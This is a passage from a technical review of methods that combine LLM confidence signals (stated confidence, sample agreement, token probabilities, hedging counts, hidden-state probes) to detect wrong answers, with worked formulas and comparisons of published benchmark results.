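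The random choice also discards information. If one sample gives answer A with 95% confidence and the other gives B with 60%, A is the obvious choice. Confidence-weighted voting, which attracted attention in 2025, adds up the stated confidence behind each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. It uses the same two signals as the hybrid, but to choose an answer rather than to judge whether that answer deserves trust. A method can improve accuracy without making the remaining errors easier to detect.

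### Why the weights hardly matter

Del and colleagues also varied the weight λ on agreement from 0 to 1, with 1 − λ on stated confidence. AUROC stayed nearly the same over a wide range and fell only near 0 and 1, where one signal has little or no weight. They conclude that equal weights are sufficient in practice.

At two samples there is a simple reason for this. A matching pair scores 0.5λ more for agreement than a differing pair. Stated confidence can reverse that order only if it differs by more than

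$$\frac{0.5\,\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

in the other direction. With equal weights this is 0.5, or 50 percentage points. If all stated percentages lie between 80 and 100, every λ above 0.29 produces the same ranking: all matching pairs come first, and stated confidence sorts the answers within each group. The insensitivity then comes from the coarseness of agreement. It does not imply that equal weights would suit two finely graded signals, such as a probe and a token probability, where the best weights depend on each signal's strength and their within-class correlation.

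The rank correlation between the two signals rises with more samples, which Del and colleagues take as a sign that the signals complement each other most when few samples are available. In mathematics, where the correlation was lowest, the equal-sample gain shrank with more samples. In humanities the correlation also rose, but the gain was 0.045 with two samples, 0.041 with five and 0.044 with eight. Some of the rise in correlation may also come from finer agreement scores, since two samples leave many questions tied.

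### Hedging in place of a second sample

A reasoning trace already contains signs of doubt, and these cost nothing extra to read. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count two kinds of expression in the trace. Hedges such as "maybe" express doubt, and phrases such as "let me check" indicate that the model is testing its work. With h hedges and v checks, the hedge-to-verify ratio is

$$\text{HVR} = \frac{h}{v+1}$$

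so six hedges give a ratio of 2 with two checks and 1 with five. The word lists are specific to each model. An automatic procedure starts from general lists of hedging and checking words, then searches 90 ungraded traces for phrases with similar meanings.

Stated confidence V runs from 0 to 1, while the ratio has no upper limit. To put them on the same scale, the method subtracts each signal's mean and divides by its standard deviation (written z) before adding:

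$$s = z(-\text{HVR}) + z(V)$$

This avoids the problem of scale that may have spoiled the plain sum in the CoCoA tests, and it needs no graded answers.

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Four open-weight models gave full traces. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only summaries of their reasoning. The AUROCs, averaged over the 21 combinations of model and dataset, were:

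| Score | Traces per answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 1 | 0.696 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.741 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.745 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 1 | 0.751 |
| Trace length plus stated confidence | 1 | 0.775 |
| SELFDOUBT | 1 | 0.790 |

SELFDOUBT improves on the better of its two parts by 0.039, with no extra sampling on either side. It beat stated confidence in 16 of the 21 comparisons, lost in four and tied in one. It is less clear whether counting hedges is better than measuring the length of the trace, because the difference of 0.014 between the last two rows was not statistically significant. On full traces, SELFDOUBT scored 0.798 and the combination with length scored 0.766, but on summaries the scores were 0.778 and 0.788. Longer traces have more room for hedges, so the ratio may partly measure length.

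SELFDOUBT did worse than one of its two parts alone when the other part was weak. For Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, stated confidence carried so little information that the ratio alone did better than the sum. This is expected when a sum gives equal weight to signals that aren't equally informative. For Gemini, the summaries contained too few hedging words for the ratio to be useful.

A quarter of the 5,455 answers had traces without a single hedge, and 96.1% of those answers were correct. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 53% of answers had hedge-free traces, and 98.1% of those were correct. Gemini produced only seven such answers, of which four were correct. Pandey and colleagues reviewed the 54 hedge-free answers graded as wrong and counted only eight as genuine errors, attributing the rest to bad answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions. They therefore put the accuracy of hedge-free answers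 at 99.4%. But they didn't review the hedge-free answers graded as correct, and doing so might have found wrong answers that had been graded as correct.

### Confidence relative to other answers

Stated confidence can also be inconsistent. A model may give 90% confidence for one answer and, when asked about a rival answer, 90% for that as well. Two recent methods address this by using the sampled answers to force a comparison.

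Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, turn the samples into a multiple-choice question. The method works as follows:

1. The model gives the answer to be scored, plus eight further samples in the main tests.
2. An inference model groups answers with compatible meanings, and one answer from each group becomes an option.
3. The method adds "None of the above" and shows the options to the same model.
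4. The probability that the model gives to the letter of the original answer is the confidence score.

For the Chipmunks question, the options might be A) David Seville, B) Alvin and C) None of the above. Unlike BSDetector, which averages two separate numbers, this method uses agreement only indirectly, because the options do not include how many samples supported each answer. The final step also requires token probabilities.

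The tests covered seven open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Without the samples the method reduces to P(True). A further test kept the samples but skipped the grouping. The AUROCs ranged as follows across the seven models:

| Version | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.924 to 0.940 | 0.821 to 0.853 |
| Samples without grouping | 0.874 to 0.914 | 0.741 to 0.787 |
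| No samples, or P(True) | 0.737 to 0.890 | 0.609 to 0.799 |

The full method was best in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. Grouping matters because different wordings of the same answer would otherwise split its probability. If "David Seville" and "Ross Bagdasarian", two names for the same person, were separate options, the model might assign 45% to each instead of 90% to one answer. In four of the 14 combinations, using ungrouped options did worse than using no options.

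The method also had the lowest Brier score (the average squared difference between the confidence and the grade of 0 or 1) of the four compared. For Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA it was 0.084, compared with 0.117 for P(True) and 0.120 for a rescaled semantic entropy. Cao and colleagues did not compare their method with a weighted average of P(True) and agreement, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from showing the model its alternatives and how much any combination of the two signals would have achieved.

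DiNCo (distractor-normalized coherence) makes a similar comparison using only text. As Wang and Zhang describe it, the model produces several candidate answers, each with a stated confidence c. The one with the highest confidence becomes the answer y, and the others serve as distractors. The method then divides the answer's confidence by the total confidence in incompatible answers:

$$c_{\text{norm}}(y) = \frac{c(y)}{\max\left(1,\; c(y) + \sum_{y'} c(y')\,w_{\text{unique}}(y')\,w_{\text{contra}}(y')\right)}$$

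The weight w_unique reduces the influence of distractors that repeat one another. The weight w_contra is close to 1 when a distractor contradicts the answer and close to 0 otherwise. An inference model supplies both weights. The final score is the plain average of c_norm and agreement.

Suppose the model states 95% for "David Seville", 80% for "Ross Bagdasarian" and 40% for "Alvin". If the inference model correctly treats the first two as names for the same man, only "Alvin" counts as a competing answer. The normalized confidence is then 0.95/1.35, or 0.70, and averaging it with an agreement of 0.90 gives a final score of 0.80. If the inference model instead treats the two names as contradictory, the normalized confidence drops to 0.95/2.15, or 0.44, agreement drops to 0.70, and the final score is 0.57. A single misjudgment about meaning therefore distorts both confidence and agreement, and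 this shared error limits the benefit of combining them.

### Changing the prompt between answers

SteerConf obtains its variation from the prompt. It asks the same question several times with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident, on the theory that well-founded confidence should change little. Three quantities go into the score: the mean stated confidence μ, the standard deviation σ of the stated confidences, and the share κ of prompts that produced the most common answer. SteerConf multiplies them as follows:

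$$s_{\text{SteerConf}} = \mu \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu} \cdot \kappa$$

Suppose five prompts produce stated confidences of 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and four of the five answers match. Then μ is 0.77, σ is 0.16, the middle factor is 0.83 and κ is 0.80, for a score of 0.51. Even if all five answers matched, the score would be only 0.64. A model that follows the cautious instructions lowers μ and raises σ, whether or not its answer is right. If this happens on every question, the ranking may not change, but the score will be too low to read as a probability.

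### How the hybrids ranked in June 2026

The original papers on these methods used different models, prompts and baselines. Wang and Zhang ran the same tests on 24 methods, using 500 questions per dataset and five samples for methods that sample repeatedly. They tested the methods on two versions of Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA had open-ended questions, while TruthfulQA was multiple-choice. For DiNCo, they used a simplified version in which the model gives five candidate answers in a single response.

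The table shows average AUROCs for selected methods. "Probability list" refers to verbalized probability distribution, in which the model lists several possible answers with percentages that add up to 100. SelfCheckGPT measures how often the samples contradict the answer. A dash means the comparison did not include the method.

| Method | Open questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.722 | 0.758 |
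| Probability list, one sample | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.692 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | – |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | – |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | – |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.765 |
| Stated confidence, five samples | 0.808 | 0.809 |
| Probability list, five samples | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| UF Calibration | – | 0.856 |
| T3 | – | 0.858 |

On open questions, SteerConf had the highest average, but its lead of 0.001 over the probability list with five samples is too small to be meaningful. Of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, SteerConf was best in five and DiNCo in one. Some form of stated confidence averaged over several samples was best in the other six.

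Wang and Zhang classify those averaged scores as verbalization, not as hybrids, but they also observe that a few inconsistent samples can noticeably lower the aggregated confidence. This suggests that agreement affects the score. If so, the averaged scores are also hybrids under this report's definition. With them counted as hybrids, most methods that use both signals scored between 0.79 and 0.83 on open questions, including methods with no explicit formula for combining the two. Agreement alone reached at most 0.783, and stated confidence from one sample at most 0.771.

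BSDetector is the exception, scoring slightly below SelfCheckGPT even though it also uses a self-assessment. On TriviaQA with GPT-5-mini, its AUROC was 0.708, compared with 0.787 for a single stated percentage. Its weights and three-way self-assessment date from a time when models almost always gave confidences above 90%. Newer models may give more useful percentages, and a choice between "correct", "incorrect" and "not sure" would discard that information.

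Methods that ranked answers well were not always well calibrated. The probability list with five samples had an average ECE of 0.086 on open questions, compared with 0.127 for DiNCo, 0.162 for SteerConf and 0.173 for BSDetector. SteerConf did worst with GPT-5-mini on CoQA, where its ECE was 0.44 even though the model answered 96% of the questions correctly. Wang and Zhang attribute this to the model's sensitivity to the most cautious prompt, as the example with five prompts would suggest.

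SteerConf also lost its advantage on multiple-choice questions. Its AUROC of 0.765 on TruthfulQA was barely above that of a single stated percentage and well below that of averaged percentages. The two best methods there, T3 and UF Calibration, both use the known options. T3, which Wang and Zhang classify as explanation-based, has the model write an argument for each option before it assigns probabilities. UF Calibration, which they classify as a hybrid, multiplies one minus the entropy of the sampled answers by a measure of how firmly the model sticks to its choice. It gets that measure by replacing the chosen option with "all other options are wrong" and checking whether the model selects the replacement.

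## Training a combiner on graded answers

BSDetector gives agreement a weight of 0.7 for every model and task, and CoCoA always multiplies its two parts. A tester who has graded answers can fit the weights to them instead. However, grading takes work, and the fitted rule may overfit the graded sample.

### From a table of signals to one score

The tester begins with a table that has one row per answer, one column per signal and a last column for the grade. With invented numbers, it might start like this:

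| Answer | Likelihood | Agreement | Stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0 |

A fitting procedure then searches for a rule that uses the signal columns to give high scores to rows graded correct and low scores to the others. The tester applies this rule unchanged to new answers, which have signals but no grade. The studies below mostly use four kinds of rule.

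The simplest combiner is the constrained weighted average, whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. It can give a useless signal zero weight but can't subtract one signal from another. No simple formula gives the weights that maximize AUROC, which changes in small jumps whenever two answers swap places in the ranking. Bouchard and Chauhan use Optuna, a search program that tries many sets of weights and keeps the best.

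Logistic regression drops both restrictions on the weights and adds an offset:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k s_k$$

Suppose the fit gives an offset of −6 and weights of 2 for likelihood, 4 for agreement and 3 for stated confidence. The Chipmunks answer scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.95 on these signals, so z = −6 + 1.60 + 2.80 + 2.85 = 1.25. The estimated probability that the answer is correct is then 0.78. If the inference model recognizes the stage name, agreement rises to 0.90, z rises to 2.05 and the probability rises to 0.89.

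The S-shaped curve never changes the order of two answers, so for AUROC, logistic regression is a weighted sum that differs from the constrained average only in allowing negative weights and in how it finds them. It picks the weights that make the observed grades most probable, which a computer can do quickly. When two signals are near-duplicates, such as two agreement scores from the same samples, the fit may give one a weight of 12 and the other −10 because those weights happen to suit the graded rows. The usual remedy is regularization, a penalty on large weights, and the tester chooses its strength by cross-validation.

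Neither of these rules lets one signal's influence depend on another. For example, the plain probability of an answer predicts errors far better when the answer is short, but a weighted sum gives it the same weight at every length. A decision tree can split answers by length first and use the probability only for the short ones. Its yes-or-no tests sort each answer into a leaf, and the answer's score is the share of graded answers in that leaf that were correct.

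A single tree is unstable because changing a few rows can change its first split and everything below it. To reduce this instability, a random forest averages the scores of several hundred trees, each grown on a random resample of the rows, with a random subset of the signals available at each split. Gradient boosting adds small trees in sequence, fitting each to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. Both methods can represent thresholds and interactions, but they need more data, can only approximate a smooth weighted sum with many small steps, and can produce a score that falls when agreement rises.

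### The tuned average

The work of Bouchard and Chauhan, then both at the healthcare company CVS Health, is the starting point for the later studies. The first version, which Bouchard and Chauhan released in April 2025, gave a mixed picture. They used F1, a measure that requires a threshold for accepting answers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, recall is the share of correct answers that the threshold accepts, and F1 combines them:

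$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On answers from Google's Gemini 1.0, the tuned average beat the best single scorer on one of six benchmarks, tied on two and lost on three.

The revised version covers Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, two each for open factual questions, school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The signals included agreement scores, token probabilities (except for GPT-3.5) and verdicts from three models acting as judges. Bouchard and Chauhan fitted and tested the weights using five-fold cross-validation. The tuned average had the highest AUROC in 18 of the 24 model-benchmark pairs, and the highest F1 in 16. They report the same counts in a version for the NeurIPS 2025 conference.

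| Model | Highest AUROC | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

So the weak F1 result for Gemini 1.0 remained after the revision, but the results for the two GPT models look much better. The comparison was also a hard test for the average, because it used whichever single scorer had done best on the test answers in each setting. The best scorer was an agreement score in 11 settings, a judge in eight and a token-probability score in five, so a user who chose one kind of signal in advance would often have missed the best one.

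F1 is a poor measure of error detection on the easiest benchmark, AI2-ARC, a set of school science questions. The best scorer for Gemini 1.0 had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1.00 there. Accepting every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time gives the same precision and recall, and an F1 of 0.97, without detecting any errors. It would not give a high AUROC, so the AUROC result (18 of 24) deserves more weight than the F1 result (16 of 24).

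### Nineteen signals and 100 graded answers

Bakman and colleagues tested how well a combiner works when trained on only 100 graded answers. They computed 19 signals for Llama 3 8B and 16 for GPT-4o-mini, leaving out the three that need the model's internals. The test sets were 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K.

They prepared the signals in three ways before combining them: leaving them raw, standardizing them as SELFDOUBT does, or applying isotonic regression. Isotonic regression uses the grades to turn a score into an estimated probability, on the sole assumption that a more confident score never means a lower chance of being right. Some of the resulting PRRs were:

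| Combiner | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single signal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average, raw | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average, standardized | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Average, isotonic | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Linear model, raw | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Linear model, standardized | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
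| Linear model, isotonic | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree, isotonic | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Averaging raw scores fails because the signal with the largest numbers dominates, as happened with the plain sum in the CoCoA tests. Once the signals are standardized to the same scale, their plain average matches or beats the best signal on TriviaQA but still falls short of it on GSM8K. Equal weights work well when signals are similarly strong, and some of the 19 were probably much weaker than others in mathematics. Weighting each standardized signal by its PRR on the 100 graded answers raised the GSM8K results from 0.62 to 0.66 and from 0.67 to 0.69, which closed part of the gap to the best signal.

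The linear model is the safest choice in the table. With isotonic inputs it gained 0.04, 0.00, 0.03 and 0.03 over the best single signal. Its worst result, 0.72 with raw inputs on TriviaQA, is a little odd, because a linear model can undo any rescaling by adjusting its weights. In theory, raw and standardized inputs should therefore give the same ranking. A penalty on large weights would break this equivalence, because a signal with small raw values needs a large weight. Stopping the fit early would also break it.

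Bakman and colleagues say the gain can reach 0.06. This matches the gain from the standardized average on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini, the most favorable of the four settings. The linear model's average gain of 0.025 is a more realistic expectation.

The figure of 100 graded answers also slightly understates how many are needed, because two of the 19 signals, a small transformer that reads token probabilities and a probe on the hidden activations, needed graded answers for their own training. When Bakman and colleagues repeated the experiment without trained signals, combining the remaining ones still beat the best single signal among them.

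The single decision tree did far worse than the best signal. Decision trees are unstable, and one grown on 100 rows has few leaves. If it keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, it can only output 0 or 1, so it can't rank answers that receive the same score. This greatly lowers its PRR and AUROC.

### Four newer models, five sets of questions

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, August 2026) is a much larger test of trained combiners. It compares all four kinds on answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The short-answer part uses 1,000 questions from each of five datasets: BigMath and OpenR1-Math (mathematics), HotpotQA and SimpleQA (factual questions), and DROP (questions about a passage that require steps such as counting). The study also covers code, long answers and transferring a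 combiner to a second dataset.

Each short answer had 19 scores. Six used only the answer's token probabilities, seven measured agreement among ten further samples, and four combined token probabilities with agreement, including a version of CoCoA. The other two were stated confidence and P(True). Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers against the references. Two people checked 400 of the grades and agreed with the model on 98.8% and 96.2%, and with each other on 97.5%.

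Chauhan and colleagues randomly split each dataset 25 times into 700 answers for fitting and 300 for testing. They used five-fold cross-validation on the fitting part to choose each combiner's settings, such as penalty strength or tree depth. The AUROCs below are averages over the 25 test parts. Each cell gives the best single scorer first and the best of the four trained combiners second.

| Dataset | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
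|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 0.857 / 0.850 | 0.824 / 0.882 | 0.839 / 0.853 | 0.846 / 0.878 |
| OpenR1-Math | 0.861 / 0.902 | 0.832 / 0.898 | 0.811 / 0.819 | 0.738 / 0.778 |
| DROP | 0.699 / 0.741 | 0.687 / 0.740 | 0.715 / 0.767 | 0.647 / 0.703 |
| HotpotQA | 0.818 / 0.822 | 0.807 / 0.841 | 0.737 / 0.771 | 0.758 / 0.785 |
| SimpleQA | 0.817 / 0.832 | 0.845 / 0.863 | 0.838 / 0.874 | 0.784 / 0.782 |

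The trained combiner does better in 18 of the 20 settings, with an average gain of 0.031 across all 20. The average gain is largest on DROP (0.051) and smallest on SimpleQA (0.017). By model, the average gain is 0.046 for Gemini Pro and 0.019 for Gemini Flash.

The strength of each signal varies greatly between models, so fixed weights that suit one model would fail on another. This is a good reason to fit the weights. On SimpleQA, the length-normalized probability had an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.54, close to guessing, for Gemini Pro. P(True) reached 0.86 on both mathematics sets for Gemini Flash but only 0.68 and 0.64 for GPT-4o.

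### Luck on both sides of the comparison

Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single scorer by its test results. They point out that no user could do this, and conclude that the combiner's gain over a scorer chosen beforehand would be at least as large. But they also picked the best of the four combiners by its test results, so the argument is incomplete. The next table checks it using their separate results for each combiner, which are given to two decimals. It fixes one combiner for all 20 settings and compares it with the single scorer that did best on the test.

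| Combiner | Average gain in AUROC | Ahead | Equal | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained weighted average | 0.013 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.014 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Logistic regression | 0.017 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Random forest | 0.026 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Best of the four in each setting | 0.031 | 18 | 0 | 2 |

A user who chose a random forest in advance would have kept most of the gain, even compared with a rival method chosen in hindsight. Logistic regression would have kept little more than half of it. Chauhan and colleagues still recommend logistic regression as the best balance, because it needs fewer graded answers and also does well on long answers.

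The printed intervals, mostly ±0.01 or ±0.02, are too narrow for new questions because they measure only how much the average varies over 25 splits of the same 1,000 questions. Gemini Flash answered 93% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so there are about 930 right answers and 70 wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.82 on that many answers has a 95% interval of about ±0.04 by the standard-error formula used earlier, twice the printed interval.

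The gain is a difference between two scores on the same answers, so it is less uncertain than either score. For a dataset with 750 right and 250 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.80 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two estimates, the standard error of the difference is about 0.009. The average gain of 0.031 would be more than three standard errors. In 13 of the 20 settings, the gain exceeds 0.02 and is probably real. The other five gains and both losses are too small to be strong evidence. The 20 settings are also not independent, because all four models answered the same questions.

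For Gemini Flash on OpenR1-Math, the weighted average reached 0.80, while P(True) alone reached 0.86. A weighted average can give P(True) all the weight, so with the best weights it can't do worse than P(True) on the fitting data. Overfitting might explain some of the shortfall on the test data, but 0.06 is a large gap with 700 graded answers. More likely, the search missed the best weights. Optuna tried 1,000 combinations of 19 weights. If it draws each weight between 0 and 1 and then rescales them to add up to 1, a typical try gives each signal about 5% of the weight, and few tries put nearly all the weight on one signal. If the search did miss the best weights, the weighted average ranks low in the table partly because of the search rather than the averaging rule itself.

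### How many graded answers are enough

Chauhan and colleagues measured how the gain grows with the number of graded answers by repeating every fit with 100 to 700 of them, in steps of 100. The weighted average often stopped improving at 100 to 200. Logistic regression needed 200 to 300 in most short-answer settings, and on some datasets, such as OpenR1-Math, it was still improving at 400 to 500. The random forest and gradient boosting needed 300 to 500. In their discussion, Chauhan and colleagues say logistic regression needs 100 to 200, which is fewer than their own curves show for short answers.

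These totals can be misleading because a combiner learns from the contrast between right and wrong answers, and either may be scarce. Gemini Pro was right on 94% of the HotpotQA questions, so a regression trained on 100 graded answers would have to fit 19 weights with only about six errors to learn from. Collecting 50 errors would take more than 800 graded answers. GPT-4o-mini has the opposite problem on SimpleQA, where it answers only about eight of every 100 questions correctly.

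Chauhan and colleagues argue that training a combiner requires no extra grading, since a user needs graded answers anyway to find out which single scorer is best. That seems right, and it is probably the best practical argument for combining, but it does not cover the computation needed to produce the signals. The full set requires ten extra samples per answer, up to 55 comparisons between pairs of texts for a single clustering score, and further calls in which the model assesses its own answer. The best single scorer sometimes needs much less computation. On BigMath, P(True) alone beat every combiner for Gemini Flash with one extra call. For GPT-4o on the same questions, token probabilities reached 0.839 with no extra calls, compared with 0.853 for the full set.

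*Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) had already proposed a method that finds the best-performing subset of signals within any fixed compute budget and combines only those. In its tests, these combinations matched and often beat single scores that needed significantly more compute. Chauhan and colleagues tested what happens when some signals are unavailable, but they did not search for subsets that need little compute.

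### Text only, or token probabilities only

They trained two restricted combiners on the short answers. One used only signals that a user can compute from text, and the other used only the token probabilities of the answer itself, with no further samples. Averaged over the 20 settings, the AUROCs were:

| Signals available | Best single scorer | Best trained combiner | Gain | Settings ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
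| All 19 | 0.788 | 0.819 | 0.031 | 18 |
| Text only | 0.758 | 0.787 | 0.028 | 19 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 | 0.007 | 11 |

The text-only combiner scores 0.033 lower on average than the full combiner, a difference about as large as the gain from combining. A user who has only text and trains a combiner does about as well as a user who has token probabilities and picks the best single scorer. Chauhan and colleagues describe the text-only combiner as nearly as effective as the full one, but the 19 of 20 count they cite compares it with the best text-only scorer.

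The text-only combiner loses most on mathematics, where it is 0.054 below the full one across two sets, compared with 0.010 across the two sets of factual questions. For the Gemini models, P(True), which needs token probabilities, was the best or nearly the best single scorer on mathematics, except on OpenR1-Math with Gemini Pro, where agreement did better. Text-only signals are therefore a reasonable substitute on factual questions, which matters for the newest commercial models that no longer return token probabilities.

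In one setting, Gemini Flash on HotpotQA, the text-only combiner scored 0.857, higher than the 0.822 of the full combiner with all 19 signals. Extra signals can hurt when a combiner has only about 50 wrong answers to learn from. But the two rows are not strictly comparable, and some of the 0.035 difference may come from that. The best text-only scorer is listed at 0.828 and the best scorer overall at 0.818, which is impossible if both were selected the same way on the same test answers, since the overall set includes the text-only scorers. If the full combiner is compared with the 0.828 scorer instead, its narrow win on HotpotQA becomes a loss, and its total falls from 18 wins to 17.

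Combining token-probability scores with each other hardly helps. The formula for two signals would predict this, because the average, minimum and product of the same token probabilities share most of their noise. About two thirds of the small total gain comes from two settings, OpenR1-Math with Gemini Flash and OpenR1-Math with GPT-4o-mini.

### CoCoA as a rival

Chauhan and colleagues also report that trained combiners consistently beat CoCoA. CoCoA was never the top scorer overall, though it was the best untrained scorer for Gemini Pro on BigMath (0.82) and HotpotQA (0.81). Because CoCoA already combines two signals, the trained combiners' gain over a truly single signal in those settings would be larger than their gain over the "best single scorer".

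Chauhan and colleagues also tested a different version of CoCoA. The original multiplies two uncertainties, but theirs multiplies two confidences, the length-normalized probability and the similarity to the samples. The two products can rank answers differently. Suppose answer A has a probability of 0.5 per token and a similarity of 1.0, and answer B has 0.8 for both. The original formula gives A an uncertainty of 0, because every sample matches, and B an uncertainty of −ln 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.04. The product of confidences is 0.50 for A and 0.64 for B, so A looks less reliable. The results are good evidence against relying on the product of confidences, but weaker evidence against the original CoCoA.

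### Two verdicts on logistic regression

In a footnote to the first version of their paper, Bouchard and Chauhan wrote that logistic regression had done worse than most of the signals it combined. The corresponding footnote in the revised version omits this remark. Sixteen months after the first version, they and another co-author recommended logistic regression.

A shortage of graded answers probably doesn't explain the first result. The revised study fitted its weights on 800 answers at a time, while the linear model of Bakman and colleagues did well with 100. Newer models and signals could make a regression gain more, but they don't explain why the earlier one fell below most of its inputs. A regression can always reproduce the ranking of its best input by giving the others no weight, so that result suggests a fault in the fitting or the scoring. Chauhan and colleagues tuned the penalty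 over a wide range, from very strong to very weak. An untuned penalty could have lowered the earlier regression's accuracy, but it would rarely do so by that much.

The threshold may be the better explanation. The first version judged scorers by F1, and logistic regression software normally accepts an answer when its estimated probability is above 0.5. Gemini 1.0 was right on 15% of the questions in PopQA, one of the six benchmarks. In the revised results, the best scorer there had an F1 of 0.54 at a threshold where 45% of the accepted answers were correct. A regression with accurate probabilities would put many of those answers below 0.5 and reject them. If it accepted 40 of 1,000 answers and 28 were correct, its precision would be 0.70, but its recall would be 28/150, or 0.19, and its F1 would be 0.29. It could rank the answers better than any of its inputs and still have a lower F1 than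 most of them. This is a guess about what happened in 2025, but it fits the later results better than an explanation based on any weakness in the method.

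## Adding hidden-state features and other signals from a single answer

Chauhan and colleagues raised AUROC by only 0.007 when they combined token-probability scores with each other, so a hybrid that avoids sampling needs a different kind of second signal from the same answer. The main candidate is the model's hidden activations.

### Raw activations or a probe's score

A tester can add the raw activations to the table of signals, which expands each row from three columns to several thousand, and train one classifier on everything. Alternatively, the tester can train a probe on the activations separately and add only its score as one more column. Raw activations let the classifier find interactions, such as an activation that matters only when the token probabilities are high, while the probe's score adds only one weight for a logistic regression to fit.

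*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) compresses the activations before any training. It takes every second layer and measures in two ways how much the hidden state changes from one selected layer to the next, then does the same for the attention weights. A 32-layer model yields 60 numbers, regardless of layer width. The method adds statistics of the token probabilities and trains a small neural network on about 600 answers. On HalluScore, a set of Arabic questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 for Phi-4-mini, only slightly better than chance, to 0.80 for Aya.

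### Overfitting, feature selection and stacking

Each layer of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 activations per token. Barring exact coincidences in the activations, a linear classifier with that many inputs can perfectly separate any 4,097 answers into right and wrong, even if the grades are assigned at random. A perfect fit on 600 graded answers is therefore no evidence that the activations contain information about correctness.

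Picking the best activations one at a time does not avoid the problem. Across 600 answers, an activation unrelated to correctness will typically have a correlation of about 0.04 with the grades, positive or negative. If 8,192 such activations were independent, the largest correlation would be about 0.16, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.59 when there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The tester must therefore select activations using only the fitting part, as with any other tuning.

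Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, started from 8,192 activations for the Llama models, half from the last token of the question and half from the last token of the answer. They kept 300: 100 selected by a lasso regression, which shrinks most weights to zero, another 100 with the highest mutual information with the grade, and another 100 with the highest correlation with it. They then gave a random forest these activations and 20 features based on token probabilities. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* instead uses principal component analysis, which replaces 24,576 activations with a smaller set of weighted sums that capture most of their variation. This step doesn't use the grades, so it can't overfit to them, but it can discard a small variation that predicts errors.

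A probe does much better on the answers it was trained on than on new ones, so a combiner fitted on its scores for those training answers will give it too much weight. Stacking avoids this. The tester divides the fitting part into five folds, trains the probe on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until every answer has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on it. The tester fits the combiner on these out-of-fold scores, then retrains the probe on the whole fitting part for use on new answers.

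Suppose agreement has an AUROC of 0.80, and a probe reaches 0.99 on its training answers but only 0.65 on new ones. If the two signals are independent within each class and the combiner is fitted on the probe's training scores, the formula for two signals gives the probe 73% of the weight. The hybrid then reaches 0.74 on new answers, which is worse than agreement alone. If the combiner is fitted on out-of-fold scores instead, the probe gets 31% of the weight and the hybrid reaches 0.82.

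*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tries to flag individual wrong tokens within an answer. Its 33 engineered features reached an AUROC of 0.770 to 0.833, and appending hidden states lowered this to between 0.748 and 0.793. The paper attributes the drop to noise in the hidden states, since probes on them alone reached at most 0.637. But some of the drop may come from how the hidden states were added. A combiner that received only a probe's out-of-fold score, instead of the hidden states themselves, could have given that score almost no weight.

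### What activations add to other signals from the same answer

Liu and colleagues trained one random forest on the token-probability features and another that could also use activations. The table shows the AUROC without activations first, then with them.

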